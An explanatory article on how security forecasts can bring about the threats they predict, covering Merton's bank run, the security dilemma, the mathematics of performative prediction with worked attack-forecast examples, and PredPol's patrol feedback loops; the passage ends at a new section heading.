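# Predictive models in security: how forecasts can create the threats they predict

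## How a forecast can change what it forecasts

Predictive models in security are statistical or computer models that estimate how likely an unwelcome event is, such as a burglary on a particular street, a shooting by a particular person, a default on a loan, or an attack by another state. Police forces, lenders, intelligence agencies and governments use these estimates to decide where to send officers, whom to watch, what interest to charge and when to put troops on alert. Those decisions can change how likely the event is. Machine learning researchers call a prediction that changes its own outcome in this way a performative prediction. It may be a self-fulfilling forecast, which makes the predicted outcome more likely, or a self-defeating forecast, which makes it less likely, as a warning does when people heed it.

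In the 1920s, long before predictive software, the economist Oskar Morgenstern argued that an economic forecast with enough authority would set off economic activity and so change the outcome it predicted. According to *Performative Prediction* (2023), he thought this problem affected predictions about society in general but not predictions about nature.

### Merton's bank

The usual name for the effect comes from *The Self-Fulfilling Prophecy* (1948), by the sociologist Robert K. Merton. Merton imagined a solvent, well-run bank in 1932, the Last National. A rumour spreads that it is insolvent. Depositors queue to withdraw their savings, and the queue alarms other depositors. Since no bank keeps enough cash to repay everyone at once, the Last National fails, making the rumour true. Merton contrasted this with predictions of the return of Halley's comet, which have no effect on its orbit.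 He added that such errors last because whoever spread the rumour can cite the bank's failure as proof of having been right. He also gave the example of two governments that believe war between them is inevitable. Each answers the other's moves with "defensive" moves of its own, and the growing stockpiles help bring about the war.

Merton mentioned the opposite of a self-fulfilling prophecy, which he called the "suicidal prophecy", only in a footnote. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (Fybish and Susnjak, 2025) uses a hospital example of each throughout its review. In the self-defeating example, a model flags a patient as likely to return to hospital soon after discharge, so staff arrange extra care and the patient stays at home. In the self-fulfilling example, a model predicts that a patient will die, so doctors withdraw life-saving treatment and the patient dies.

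Many forecasts come true simply because they were right, so identifying a self-fulfilling one requires a test. In *Self-Fulfilling Prophecies*, Biggs (2011) describes a process in which someone believes something about a person or institution, acts on the belief, and thereby makes it true. The test is to imagine that the belief had been different and everything else had been the same. If the outcome would have changed too, the belief helped to produce it; otherwise, the belief merely followed the facts. Biggs insists that the outcome must really occur, so a teacher who wrongly thinks that a pupil has improved is showing confirmation bias rather than fulfilling a prophecy.

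Merton's own example does rather badly on this test. Correia, Luck and Verner (2026), in *Bank Failures*, set out a simple model of when a run can matter. A bank holds cash C and loans L and owes its depositors D. The loans will eventually pay back θ for each dollar lent, but the bank cannot turn them into cash today. If withdrawals use up the cash, a receiver takes over and a fraction ρ of the loans' value is lost. The bank is insolvent, with or without a run, when

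θL < D − C.

A run can destroy a solvent bank only when the loans would cover the remaining deposits in the bank's hands but not in the receiver's:

(1 − ρ)θL < D − C ≤ θL.

Suppose a bank has 10 in cash, 90 in loans and 90 in deposits, and receivership would destroy a fifth of the loans' value. If the loans will be repaid in full (θ = 1), the bank is sound. In a run, however, the cash pays the first 10 of claims, and the loans, now worth 72, can't cover the other 80. Depositors who feared a run were therefore right to join it. At θ = 0.85 the bank fails whatever its depositors believe, and at θ = 1.15 it can survive even a run, so a rumour of a run decides the outcome only when θ is in a range between those values.

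Few real failures seem to have fallen in that band. In *Failing Banks* (2026), the same economists follow most American commercial banks from 1863 to 2024 and find that simple accounting figures predict failures well, including those that involved runs. According to a Richmond Fed summary of their research, under 8% of the banks that failed before federal deposit insurance could plausibly have been solvent banks brought down by a run. Even in the Chicago panic of June 1932, which Biggs takes to be the setting of Merton's story, the banks that failed were already weaker than the survivors. Solvent banks that faced runs usually survived by borrowing from other banks, raising capital from investors, or suspending withdrawals until the panic passed.

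The estimate is uncertain because it relies on the low recoveries from failed banks, about 75% of what creditors were owed. Low recoveries indicate earlier insolvency only if receivership itself did not destroy a great deal of value. Runs also harmed banks that did not fail. Biggs cites a study of the panic of 1893 that could not distinguish banks that suspended withdrawals and later reopened from those that came through untouched, so sound banks probably did suffer runs. Merton's mechanism is therefore real, but it rarely caused a healthy bank to fail.

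### Three routes to a forecast that looks right

A prediction of danger can seem to come true without any increase in danger. It helps to separate three routes.

A forecast can change the outcome when acting on it changes what people or states do. For example, police who expect a riot might charge an unruly crowd that would otherwise have gone home, and the crowd might fight back, starting the riot the police expected.

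Through the detection route, a forecast changes what officials observe and record, though behaviour may stay the same. For example, a police force might send extra patrols to a district its model marks as high-risk, where officers record minor offences that nobody would have noticed elsewhere. Recorded crime in the district then rises even though residents behave as before.

On the labelling route, people count the forecast, or the action it triggered, as evidence that the threat was real. For example, an agency lists a man as a possible attacker, and officers stop him five times because his name is on the list. A reviewer then takes the stops as a sign that he is dangerous.

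The outcome route creates real threats, while the detection and labelling routes create only records of threats. The offences that the extra patrols record may be genuine, but they do not show that the district has become more dangerous, or that it is more dangerous than places with fewer patrols. The routes need different remedies, because better sampling or cleaner data can correct a misleading record but will not calm a crowd that the police have just charged. The routes can also overlap, since a man whom officers stop often enough may start to behave differently towards them.

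According to Biggs, people act on a belief this shaky because acting on a false belief often does much less harm than ignoring a true one, and because waiting is very harmful. A depositor who withdraws savings from a sound bank loses an afternoon, but may lose everything by leaving them in a failing one. A police commander may reason in the same way about a crowd, and a government about a neighbour's army. Each is acting sensibly on the information available, which is part of why the outcome route is so hard to block.

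### The security dilemma

Between states, the outcome route works through the security dilemma, in which one state's defensive measures look threatening to another, which responds in kind. The best-known account is *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (1978), by Robert Jervis. Householders can put bars on their windows without threatening their neighbours, but most of what protects a country also enables it to hurt others. No higher authority can enforce states' promises, so each has to guard against what the others might do later. Before the First World War, Britain's foreign secretary, Sir Edward Grey, argued that a superior German fleet would let the German army conquer Britain, whereas no British naval victory could bring Britain any nearer to Berlin. Jervis thought this half correct, because the Germans knew that the British fleet could still seize their colonies and stop their trade.

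Jervis's spiral of mutual fear grows from two connected mistakes. Leaders don't see that their own arms alarm other countries, or that other countries may be arming because they are alarmed. A government that considers its peaceful intentions obvious will take a rival's objection to its weapons as proof of aggression. Jervis quotes a 1949 Senate hearing on the treaty that created NATO, in which Senator Tom Connally suggested that only a nation planning aggression had cause to fear the treaty. Secretary of State Dean Acheson agreed, adding the Biblical line about the guilty who flee when no one pursues. Here the labelling route leads to the outcome route, because the first government misreads the rival's real reaction as confirmation, and that misreading starts the next round of arming.

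The way analysts frame a forecast can introduce the same bias. Jervis reproduces a 1903 British army memorandum about railways near the border between Persia and Afghanistan. It favoured building after comparing three futures, in which Britain alone built a line, Russia alone built one, or both did. It left out the future in which neither country built one.

The idea of a spiral is contested. In *Three Types of Spirals*, Stephen Van Evera defines a spiral as any conflict that feeds on itself, and he argues that Jervis stunted later research by never spelling out its elements. Jervis himself also stressed the opposite danger of underestimating a real threat. British leaders who believed that fear had caused the First World War treated Hitler as a man with limited grievances and conciliated a state that did intend to expand.

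Hostile behaviour alone seldom shows whether a state is driven by greed or fear, because both can lead to the same actions. Using archival evidence, Jervis (2001), in *Was the Cold War a Security Dilemma?*, found elements of a security dilemma, above all in the arms competition after the mid-1960s, but judged that the root of the conflict was at best a clash of social systems. He also found that in crises the leaders on both sides deeply feared war and did not persuade themselves to start one. In the Cuban missile crisis, each side settled for less than it could probably have obtained. Fear of war can therefore work as a self-defeating forecast, but whether it provokes or restrains leaders has to be established case by case.

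### What an accuracy score leaves out

One way to judge a forecasting system is by its calibration, which is how closely its stated probabilities match the frequency of events. Events given a 30% chance should happen 30% of the time. Suppose a model gives each of 100 demonstrations a 70% chance of turning violent, police arrive at all of them in riot gear, and 70 turn violent. The forecasts are perfectly calibrated, whether 70 or only 20 of the demonstrations would have turned violent with ordinary policing.

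The table sets out the problem for a single warning of attack. The last column is the one that nobody gets to observe.

| Forecast | Action taken | Result | What would have happened without the forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack likely | Troops move to the border | Attack | Attack: it was coming anyway |
| Attack likely | Troops move to the border | Attack | No attack: the troops provoked it |
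| Attack likely | Troops move to the border | No attack | Attack: the troops deterred it |
| Attack likely | Troops move to the border | No attack | No attack: the alarm was false |

An accuracy score counts a forecast as correct if the predicted attack happens, even if the forecast provoked it, and as wrong if no attack happens, even if the forecast deterred one.

Medical researchers have studied this effect more carefully than security researchers have. In *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies*, van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues (2023) imagine a hospital that reserves radiotherapy for the cancer patients with the longest predicted survival. Patients with fast-growing tumours have shorter predicted survival, so they lose the treatment, even though their tumours respond better to it. They now die sooner than they would have with radiotherapy, which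 widens the gap between the two groups and makes the model even better at separating long survivors from short ones. A hospital that monitored only the model's accuracy would conclude that the model was working well. It might also withdraw a useful model whose accuracy had fallen because treatment was saving the patients the model had flagged.

They also show that, in a simple setting with two groups of patients where previously either everyone or no one received the treatment, a model that is well calibrated both before and after doctors start using it has made no difference to outcomes. The model gives each group one fixed probability. If that probability matched the frequency of the outcome before and still matches it afterwards, the frequency has not changed, so either the group's treatment stayed the same or the treatment had no effect on the frequency. After retraining, good calibration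 no longer shows that outcomes are unchanged, because a model fitted again on data gathered while it was in use can become calibrated to outcomes it helped to cause. The mathematical literature calls this condition performative stability.

Each case therefore raises the question of what would have happened without the forecast, and how anyone could know. In discussing harm, Rostami-Tabar, Greene and colleagues (2025), in *Good intentions, unintended consequences*, ask how outcomes would differ between publishing a forecast and withholding it. Once a system is in use, no one can observe what would have happened without it. De Unánue and Sobrino (2026), in *Machine Learning as Performative Materialist Practice*, give the example of a prosecutor's office that uses a score to prioritise cases. The score affects which witnesses investigators interview and which evidence they analyse, and so changes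 which cases turn out to be viable. De Unánue and Sobrino recommend comparing a model with whatever the organisation was doing before it. This is practical, but a simple before-and-after comparison also includes the effects of everything else that changed in the meantime.

Random assignment is a better test. Van Amsterdam and colleagues propose giving the model to randomly chosen care-givers and comparing their patients with those of the other care-givers. Researchers have tested teachers' expectations in a similar way, by picking pupils at random and telling teachers that they were especially promising. In a pooled analysis that Biggs reports, those pupils scored about a third of a standard deviation higher on IQ tests than the rest under the most favourable conditions. Biggs cautions that although the experiments prove a false expectation can fulfil itself, teachers' real expectations are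 mostly accurate, so the effect in ordinary classrooms may be much smaller. His caution also applies well beyond schools.

A police force could run a trial like this across its districts, but no government will randomise its nuclear alerts. Researchers studying episodes such as Operation RYAN, the Soviet search for signs of an American nuclear attack, therefore have to rely on the documentary record. Jervis doubted that even complete archives would settle how a rival would have behaved under a different policy.

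## The mathematics of predictions that change their own data

Morgenstern believed that publishing an economic forecast would spoil it. Grunberg and Modigliani (1954) replied in *The Predictability of Social Events* that a forecaster could, in principle, allow for the public's reaction in advance. They studied prices, and Herbert Simon (1954) made the same argument about elections in *Bandwagon and Underdog Effects and the Possibility of Election Predictions*. Grunberg and Modigliani distinguished private predictions, which change nothing because nobody else hears them, from public ones, which people act on. They asked when a public prediction can change events and still come true.

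Write ŷ for the published forecast, on a scale from 0 to 1, and R(ŷ) for the outcome once people have reacted to it. The forecast comes true if

ŷ = R(ŷ).

Mathematicians call such a value a fixed point of R. L. E. J. Brouwer proved that one exists if R is continuous, meaning that it has no sudden jumps. *Performative Prediction*, a survey by Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, shows why for a single number by drawing R in a square. The forecast runs along the bottom, the outcome runs up the side, and the two are equal on the diagonal. The curve of R starts at the left edge, on or above the diagonal, and ends at the right edge, on or below it. Because R has no jumps, the curve must meet the diagonal somewhere, and the forecast at that point comes true.

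Suppose a candidate would win 60% of the vote if nobody published a forecast, but some voters switch to whichever candidate is forecast to lose. Each percentage point by which the forecast exceeds 50% lowers the candidate's share by a fifth of a point. A published forecast of 60% would then lead to a result of 58%, while a forecast of 58.3% would match the result.

A proof that a correct forecast exists doesn't show how to find it. Palacio-Vera (2023), in *A reconsideration of the theory of social predictions*, points out that the forecaster has to know R, including how far people will believe the forecast, and that the correct forecast is different for each degree of belief. The paper also separates "trackers", who do what they expect others to do, as in a bank run, from "hermits", who do the opposite, like drivers avoiding a traffic jam. In a crowd of trackers who fully believe the forecaster,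 a public forecast can come true even when no correct private forecast was possible, because the announcement determines what happens.

A correct forecast may not always exist. In *On the predictability of economic events*, Jordan (1980) found that even an otherwise well-behaved model economy may have no statistically correct public prediction unless the forecaster uses a very narrow class of data. The cosmologist John Barrow, in a letter to *The Times Higher Education Supplement*, objected that Brouwer's theorem does not apply to discrete choices. His objection matters much more when one government is deciding whether to mobilise than in an election with millions of voters, where the result can change in tiny steps.

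### A model and the data it produces

The 1954 results concerned a single published number, and machine learning developed without them. Its standard theory assumes that no model can affect the source of the data. Juan Perdomo, Tijana Zrnic, Celestine Mendler-Dünner and Moritz Hardt dropped this assumption in a 2020 paper also called *Performative Prediction*, which started the current field.

Let θ be a model's parameters, the numbers that determine its predictions, and let z be one case, with its known features and its outcome. The loss ℓ(z; θ) measures how badly the model predicts z. The new element is a map D, which assigns to each θ the distribution D(θ) of cases that arises when someone uses that model to make decisions. D(θ) is the same for every θ if the model predicts eclipses, but varies with θ if the model is used to direct patrols or set interest rates.

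The performative risk of a model is its average loss on the data that its own use produces:

PR(θ) = E[ℓ(z; θ)], where z comes from D(θ).

Here E means "the average of". Because θ appears twice, changing the model can lower the risk either by fitting the data better or by making the data easier to fit.

A model θ* is performatively stable if no other model fits the data from D(θ*) better. It is performatively optimal if no other model has a lower performative risk. To check stability, an analyst collects data while the model is in use, fits a new model to them and sees whether it does any better. Optimality is much harder to establish. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues, 2026) explains that the analyst would have to know how every other possible model would perform on the data that model would produce, and the data already collected do not show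 this.

Perdomo and colleagues illustrate the difference between stable and optimal models with biased coins whose chance of heads depends on the forecast. Without a forecast, one type of coin lands heads with probability 0.5 + μ and the other with probability 0.5 − μ. A model forecasts 0.5 + θ for the first type and 0.5 − θ for the second, which raises the first type's chance of heads by εθ and lowers the second's by the same amount. If the loss is the squared error, the stable model has θ = μ/(1 − ε) and the optimal one has θ = μ/(1 − 2ε). With μ = 0.1 and ε = 0.3, the stable forecast for the first type is 64.3%, which matches the resulting chance of heads. The optimal forecast is 75%, although the coins then land heads only 67.5% of the time. It has the lower average squared error (0.225 against 0.230) because the exaggerated forecast makes the coins more biased and so easier to predict.

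### When retraining settles down

In symbols, each round of retraining picks the next model as follows:

θₜ₊₁ is the θ that minimises E[ℓ(z; θ)], where z comes from D(θₜ).

The central theorem of *Performative Prediction* gives conditions under which retraining reaches a stable model. If the loss is γ-strongly convex and β-smooth, and D has sensitivity ε, then retraining converges from any starting point to a single stable model whenever

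ε < γ/β.

Each round multiplies the remaining distance to the stable model by at most εβ/γ. If that ratio is 0.5, ten rounds shrink the distance at least a thousandfold.

Strong convexity requires the loss, plotted against θ, to form a bowl whose curvature is at least γ everywhere, so that error rises steeply on either side of the best model. Smoothness means that moving a case in the data by a distance r changes the slope of the loss by at most βr. Sensitivity limits how far the data can shift when the model changes, so that the distance between D(θ) and D(θ′) is at most ε times the distance between θ and θ′. The distance between distributions is the "earth mover's distance", the least work needed to reshape one pile of probability into the other, counting both how much moves and how far.

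The proof combines the three conditions. Suppose two models are a distance r apart. The data they produce differ by at most εr, so the slope of the average loss differs by at most εβr. Since the average loss has curvature of at least γ, this change in slope moves its lowest point by at most εβr/γ. If εβ/γ is below 1, each round of retraining therefore brings the two models closer together, and repeated retraining leads to the same model from any starting point.

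If any of these conditions fails, retraining may never settle. Suppose the loss is βyθ, which is linear in θ rather than bowl-shaped, with θ between −1 and 1, and using model θ produces the outcome y = εθ. If the first model is positive, retraining gives −1, then 1, and keeps alternating between the two forever, however small ε is. Perdomo and colleagues construct similar failures for losses that are not smooth and for sensitivities of γ/β or more.

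There may be no stable model if the response to forecasts changes abruptly. In another of their examples, an event is certain to happen if the forecast is below 0.5 and certain not to happen otherwise. A government would create this situation if it prevented every attack it thought likely and no others. If analysts forecast 0, the attack happens, so they raise the forecast to 1. The government then prevents the next attack, so they lower the forecast to 0 again.

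Retraining may still work when the theorem's conditions fail, but success is no longer guaranteed. *Stabilizing Performative Feedback Loops with Minimal Model Deployments* (Farina and Perdomo, 2026) describes what remains possible beyond the threshold. If D changes continuously, a stable model still exists, but finding one can be "PPAD-hard", meaning at least as hard as a family of fixed-point problems for which nobody knows a fast general method. This obstacle disappears if the user can choose at random among several models each time. With a convex loss, some random mixture is always stable, however abruptly people react, meaning that no single model would have done better on the data the mixture produced. Farina and Perdomo's method finds such a mixture by deploying roughly d·log(1/δ) models, where d is the number of parameters and δ is the error the user will tolerate. Earlier methods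 needed a number of models that grew as a power of 1/δ.

A stable model need not be optimal, but Perdomo and colleagues also proved a limit on the distance between the two:

distance ≤ 2Lε/γ,

where L is the most that the loss can change when a case moves by one unit. The argument is short. On the data that the stable model produces, switching to another model a distance r away adds at least γr²/2 to the average loss. Only the resulting shift in the data can make up for this, and the shift is worth at most Lεr. The optimal model therefore cannot be further away than 2Lε/γ.

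### An example: forecasting an attack

Imagine a long series of similar crises between the same two states. Before each one, a government announces a forecast θ of the chance that its rival will attack, and prepares for war accordingly. The preparations alarm the rival, so the true chance of attack depends on the forecast:

p(θ) = 0.3 + 0.6θ.

The formula is invented, but simple enough to check by hand. The model is the single number θ, and its loss is the squared error (y − θ)², where y is 1 if the rival attacks and 0 if not. For this loss, γ and β both equal 2, so the threshold for sensitivity is 1. The sensitivity is the formula's slope, 0.6, which is below 1, so retraining should converge.

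Analysts estimate the chance of attack at 0.3, using earlier crises in which nobody made forecasts. Once the government announces 0.3, the rival attacks in 48% of crises. The analysts retrain and announce 0.48, and the rate rises to 58.8%, then to 65.3%. Each round closes two fifths of the remaining gap to 0.75, the only value at which θ = 0.3 + 0.6θ. At that point the forecast is perfectly calibrated, because the rival attacks in 75% of crises. If the government had always announced a chance of zero, the rate would have been 30%.

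The average squared error is p(θ)(1 − θ)² + (1 − p(θ))θ², which simplifies to 0.3 − 0.2θ². It decreases as θ increases from 0 to 1.

| Forecast announced | Chance of attack | Average squared error |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.30 | 0.300 |
| 0.30 (first model) | 0.48 | 0.282 |
| 0.75 (stable) | 0.75 | 0.1875 |
| 1 (optimal) | 0.90 | 0.100 |

The most accurate forecast is therefore the most dangerous one, because announcing that war is certain makes war so likely that the forecast is rarely wrong. Since L is 1 here, the stable and optimal forecasts can be at most 0.6 apart, and they are 0.25 apart. Retraining alone would stop at the stable forecast, 0.75. A forecaster would reach 1 only by choosing forecasts for their accuracy after the rival reacts, which is one reason it is difficult to design scoring rules for forecasters who can influence outcomes.

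In their survey *Performative Prediction*, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner call the two ways of lowering performative risk "learning" and "steering". Suppose the government raises its forecast from 0.75 to 1. If the rival still attacked in 75% of crises, the average error would rise from 0.1875 to 0.25, so the new forecast describes the existing situation less accurately. The error falls to 0.1 only because the rival now attacks more often, which means the entire improvement comes from steering.

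If a forecast deters attacks, the probability of attack falls as the forecast rises. Let p(θ) = 0.3 − 0.6θ, with a floor at zero. Starting again from 0.3, retraining gives 0.12, 0.228 and 0.163, overshooting by less each time, and settles at 0.1875. The most accurate forecast is about 0.27, at which the rival attacks in about 14% of crises. Announcing 0.5 would prevent all attacks, but the average error would be 0.25, compared with 0.15 at the stable point, because the record would show repeated forecasts of even odds and no attacks.

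With a slope above 1, each retraining moves the forecast further than the last until it reaches a limit. For example, if p(θ) = 0.1 + 1.2θ, capped at 1, the chance of attack is only 10% when the forecast is zero, but retraining from 0.1 gives 0.22, 0.364, 0.537, 0.744, 0.993 and then 1. At 1 the rival always attacks and the forecast has no error, so it is both stable and optimal.

### Accurate forecasts that are worth little

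A stable model can be as inaccurate as possible, so aiming for stability is not necessarily safer, even though the optimal forecast in the first attack example is the most dangerous one. In *Outside the Echo Chamber*, Miller, Perdomo and Zrnic (2021) found a second threshold at γ/2β, half the first. Below it, and under a technical condition on D that the attack examples with a straight-line response satisfy, the performative risk is itself a bowl with one lowest point. Above it, the bowl can turn upside down. Between γ/2β and γ/β, retraining still converges, but sometimes to the top of the upturned bowl, where the performative risk is highest.

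For squared error these thresholds are 0.5 and 1, so the slope of 0.6 lies between them. Lowering the baseline in the attack example from 0.3 to 0.2 produces the worst case. With p(θ) = 0.2 + 0.6θ, retraining moves the forecast from 0.2 to 0.32, then to 0.392, and on towards 0.5, where the average error is 0.25, higher than for any other forecast. Forecasts of 0 and 1 both have an error of 0.2. In a family of examples constructed by Miller and colleagues, the gap between the stable model and the best one can be arbitrarily large. The distance bound doesn't limit the gap there, because it is as wide as the whole range of models.

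An alternative to retraining blindly is to estimate how the data respond to different models, then choose the model with the lowest predicted performative risk. To make that estimate, analysts have to try different models and watch how people react. A website can do this easily, but a government would have to announce different probabilities of war and count the attacks that followed each announcement.

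Perdomo (2025), in *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events*, proved that a forecaster can always find calibrated predictions efficiently, even if a small change in a prediction can cause a sudden jump in how people respond. The proof requires that outcomes lie in a bounded range and that predictions affect only outcomes, not people's recorded features. The method starts with an algorithm that makes forecasts one at a time and corrects itself as the outcomes arrive. One such algorithm looks for a forecast at which its past errors on similar cases cancel out. The forecaster then keeps all the rules the algorithm produced and picks one at random for each new case. With n cases, the calibration error shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/√n. This is a stronger answer to Morgenstern than the 1954 proofs, which showed that a forecast exists but not how to find it.

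Perdomo then shows that such a forecast may be of little use. Suppose the chance of an event is always 0.01 above the forecast when the forecast is 0.5 or less, and 0.01 below it otherwise. No single forecast matches the resulting chance exactly, but choosing at random between 0.5 and a number just above it is almost perfectly calibrated. It is also uninformative, because the event then behaves like a coin toss and the average squared error is about 0.25, the highest possible in this example. Forecasting either 0 or 1 would reduce the error to 0.01. If the event is an attack, a forecast of 0 makes peace almost certain and a forecast of 1 makes war almost certain, yet both score equally on accuracy.

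A different loss function can count the harm of an outcome as well as the error of a forecast. In the original attack example, suppose we add a penalty c for every attack, on a scale where 1 is the penalty for being certain and wrong. Announcing 0 then gives a lower expected loss than announcing 1 whenever c is above one third. But a government that announces no danger when the true chance is 30% is using the announcement to influence its rival rather than to forecast, and may not be believed for long.

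### A sample that agrees and a population that does not

The theorems on stability mostly assume that analysts know the whole distribution D(θ). In practice, analysts see only a sample, and the people in it may react differently from everyone else. *Performative Learning Theory* (Rodemann, Fischer-Abaigar and colleagues, 2026) studies how this affects a model's accuracy on the wider population. One of its examples is a navigation company that tests a new model on drivers in San Francisco before releasing it to the whole Bay Area.

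In the worst case, the drivers in the trial believe the forecasts and behave in ways that confirm them, while drivers elsewhere do the opposite. Each round of retraining makes the model fit the trial better and the Bay Area worse. A police force that piloted a risk model in one district before extending it to a city would face the same danger. This worst case is a mathematical limit, and Rodemann and colleagues do not claim that real samples usually behave this way. They don't need to know how people react to calculate the limit, only that the reaction is continuous and how many people in the sample changed.

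The limit becomes looser as more people in the sample react, so changing people's behaviour makes it harder to learn from them. Rodemann and colleagues illustrate this trade-off with German employment records. Job centres often give training to people whom a model rates as likely to stay unemployed, and if the training works, the prediction becomes false. Of 60,147 people who lost their jobs in 2012, 1,816 had at least one change in their records within 14 days. Treating those changes as a response to predictions, they calculated with 95% confidence that the model's average loss on the whole population would exceed its loss on the sample by no more than 0.3. Sampling error accounted for about 0.01 of this limit and the response for 0.29, although only 3% of the sample had changed. The records contain no history of predictions, so the figures only show how the formula works.

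Their practical advice is against frequent retraining. The original model, fitted before anyone had reacted, has the tightest guarantee. The later, distorted samples are useful for estimating how strongly the population will react, rather than for refitting the model.

### Several forecasters at once

Rival governments, allied intelligence agencies and competing lenders often predict the same event, and each one's forecast then affects the data of all the others. Suppose three governments announce forecasts a, b and c of the same war, and the chance of war is 0.1 + 0.4(a + b + c), capped at 1. A government that changed its own forecast while the others kept theirs fixed would measure a slope of 0.4, below both thresholds. But if all three retrain together, the slopes add up to 1.2, and their forecasts rise through 0.22 and 0.364 to 1, certain war, as in the runaway example. With only two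 governments, the slopes would add up to 0.8 and the forecasts would settle at 0.5.

Piliouras and Yu (2022) proved in *Multi-agent Performative Prediction* that when several decision-makers predict the same outcome, their models can all converge to a stable and optimal result under suitable conditions. If the decision-makers change their models too quickly, the process can become unstable and even mathematically chaotic, so it never settles and tiny initial differences grow large.

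When forecasts deter attacks, whether they settle can depend on how far they move at each retraining. Suppose three governments' forecasts, a, b and c, each lower the chance of attack, making it 0.5 − 0.4(a + b + c), with a floor at zero. If all three start at 0 and retrain fully each time, their forecasts alternate between 0.5 and 0 forever. If they move only halfway to each new estimate, their forecasts go to 0.25, then 0.225, and settle at about 0.227. Smaller steps prevent overshooting here, but they would only slow down the three governments whose forecasts provoke war.

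Most convergence proofs for several forecasters also assume a weak and smooth response. Perdomo notes an exception by Wang and colleagues (2025), who proved convergence for one model of competition between mortgage lenders. In Kakade and Foster's *Deterministic Calibration and Nash Equilibrium*, all players in a repeated game choose their actions using a single public forecast. If the forecast is calibrated in a suitable sense, their play over time approaches a mixture of Nash equilibria, in which no player would gain by acting differently alone. A Nash equilibrium can still be dangerous. Two states that are both arming may be in one, since neither would be safer if it stopped alone.

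### Where a crisis between states breaks the assumptions

The attack example relied on three assumptions that real crises violate. The first is that the rival's response grows smoothly with the forecast. But governments tend to act on thresholds, and either order a mobilisation or don't. Farina and Perdomo call the standard assumptions limiting how predictions influence people "patently false in practice", citing medicine, where doctors treat patients whose risk exceeds a fixed level.

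The effect of a threshold depends on whether the government's response to crossing it deters or provokes an attack. If a government prevents an attack only when it thinks one is likely, no forecast is stable. Suppose instead that a government puts its forces on alert when the forecast reaches 0.5, and that the alert raises the chance of attack from 0.2 to 0.8. Forecasts of 0.2 and 0.8 are then both stable and perfectly calibrated. Analysts who start below 0.5 end up accurately forecasting probable peace, while those who start above it end up accurately forecasting probable war. Neither group could tell from its record that the other forecast could also have proved accurate.

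The theory also assumes plenty of data from each version of the model. To estimate a probability near one half to within five percentage points, with 95% confidence, analysts would need about 380 comparable crises for each round of retraining. No pair of states has had nearly that many, so the slow climb from 0.3 to 0.75 does not describe well how a forecast could start a war. If a loop develops between states, it is more likely to do so within a single crisis, as analysts revise their estimates from signs such as troop movements, some of which are reactions to their own side's last alert. The basic theory does not include analysts learning from such signs.

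Finally, the theory treats D as fixed, so the same model must produce the same data whenever anyone uses it. Kehrenberg and colleagues describe this as an environment without memory, which reacts to every model as if it were the first. Later versions relax the assumption. Rodemann and colleagues let the data depend on the previous state of the population as well as on the current model, and an urn model of police patrols retains every crime that earlier patrols recorded. These versions still need a fixed rule for how one state leads to the next. A rival government can change that rule, for example by learning what the other side's warning system looks for and hiding it, or by deciding after one false alarm never to be caught unprepared again.

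## Patrol maps and the crime they record

The theory of performative prediction fits policing better than it fits crises between states, because a city produces thousands of crime reports a year, software can refit a model to them every night, and the police can act on a new forecast every morning. The best-known system of this kind is PredPol, which a company of the same name sold to police forces in Los Angeles and other American cities. It used past crimes to map places for officers to visit. When officers add what they find on those visits to the crime data, each map influences the next one.

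### From crime reports to a daily map

*Randomized Controlled Field Trials of Predictive Policing* (Mohler, Short and colleagues, 2015) describes the software that the Los Angeles police tested. It split each police division into squares 150 metres wide, about the size of a city block. Every hour it collected new reports of burglary, car theft and theft from vehicles, with the address and time of each. At four each morning it refitted the model to the previous 365 days of reports and ranked the squares by expected crime. Commanders printed a map of the top 20 and told officers to spend their spare time on patrol there.

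The ranking uses a model that seismologists developed for the aftershocks of earthquakes. The expected rate of crime in square n at time t is

λₙ(t) = μₙ + Σ θω e^(−ω(t − tᵢ)),

where the sum covers every earlier crime in that square, at times tᵢ. The background rate μₙ depends on how much crime the square has had over the year. Each crime then raises the rate for a while, because one burglary is often followed by another nearby. On average a crime sets off θ further crimes, and ω determines how quickly the added risk fades. Suppose the background rate is 0.02 crimes a day, θ is 0.2 and ω is 0.1. A burglary today adds 0.02, which doubles the rate, and half of that increase remains a week later.

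Nobody can observe which crimes were aftershocks, so the software starts by guessing the parameters and calculates how likely each crime is to have followed from an earlier one. It uses those probabilities to improve the guess, then repeats the two steps until the estimates stop changing.

The formula uses no data on who lives in a square, so PredPol's founders described it as race-neutral. But it can only count crimes the police know about. The maps also changed slowly. In one Los Angeles division, 97% of the squares on a typical day's map appeared again the next day and 62% a month later, compared with 27% and 3% for maps drawn by a human analyst. Officers following the software would therefore have kept returning to the same blocks.

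### Drug crime in Oakland

To find out how far police records differ from actual crime, researchers need data on crime that does not come from the police. For drug use, they can use a large national health survey. Lum and Isaac (2016), in *To predict and serve?*, combined this survey with a synthetic population, which is a simulated set of residents with the same demographic make-up as Oakland, California. They estimated that drug use was spread fairly evenly across the city, varying mainly with the number of people in each area. In police records for 2010, however, two largely non-white, low-income areas had about 200 times as many drug arrests as the rest of the city.

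Lum and Isaac then ran PredPol's published algorithm on the police data for every day of 2011. It would have targeted black residents for policing about twice as often as white residents, although the two groups' estimated drug use was similar. In this experiment, the algorithm only carried a pattern in the old records over into the new patrols. A feedback loop appeared in a second experiment, in which they added 20% to the crimes recorded wherever the algorithm sent officers and included the extra crimes in the next day's data. The gap in predicted crime rates between targeted and untargeted places then grew larger than it had with the original data. The simulation included no increase in drug use, so the whole effect came through detection.

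The 20% figure was an assumption, so the experiment shows how a loop could start but not how strong a real one would be. The Markup (2021) pointed out that the study did not use any predictions PredPol had made for a police force. The company responded to the study, in Mic's *Crime-prediction tool PredPol amplifies racially biased policing, study shows*, by saying that it did not forecast drug crime, because officers can enforce drug laws selectively. In defending its product this way, the company also conceded that the loop is a danger for crimes of this type.

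Lum answered other critics in *FAQs on Predictive Policing and Bias*, published by the Human Rights Data Analysis Group. The police data included reports that had not led to an arrest, so they resembled what PredPol used. The estimates placed drug use at people's homes, which is only roughly right. But the simulated loop would appear even if the estimates were wrong, because records that began as a fair sample of crime would become skewed once officers added discoveries from only some places. The argument does require patrols to discover many crimes of the type the model forecasts, which is plausible for drug possession but much less so for burglary.

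### Two districts and an urn

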